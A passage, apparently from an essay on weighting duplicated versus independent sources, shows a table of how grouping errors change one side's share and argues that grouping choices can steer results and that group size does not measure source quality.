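| The search misses 50 A texts and counts them as separate sources | 76% | 72% |
| The program wrongly puts B's 20 texts in one group | 76% | 50% |
| All 220 texts in one group | 91% | 91% |
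| 40 A texts count as separate because their writers checked the records | 72% | 67% |

If the program misses a quarter of A's texts, A still has most of the weight, and the search results in *DataDignity* suggest that such a miss is quite likely. If the program counts critical reviews as part of A's group, it also reduces the weight of the book's critics, not just its supporters.

The last row reflects a judgement about how much checking makes a reviewer independent, not an error. That judgement alone can change A's share from 5% to 67%. A developer with a view on the dispute could get almost any result by changing the groups. Publishing the groups would let others check them and try different ones.

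Group size also doesn't measure the quality of the source. Suppose 200 web pages repeat a health agency's vaccination schedule, and 20 people write separate objections to it. At a = 1, the schedule would get about 5% of the weight, even if the agency had reviewed hundreds of trials and the objectors none.
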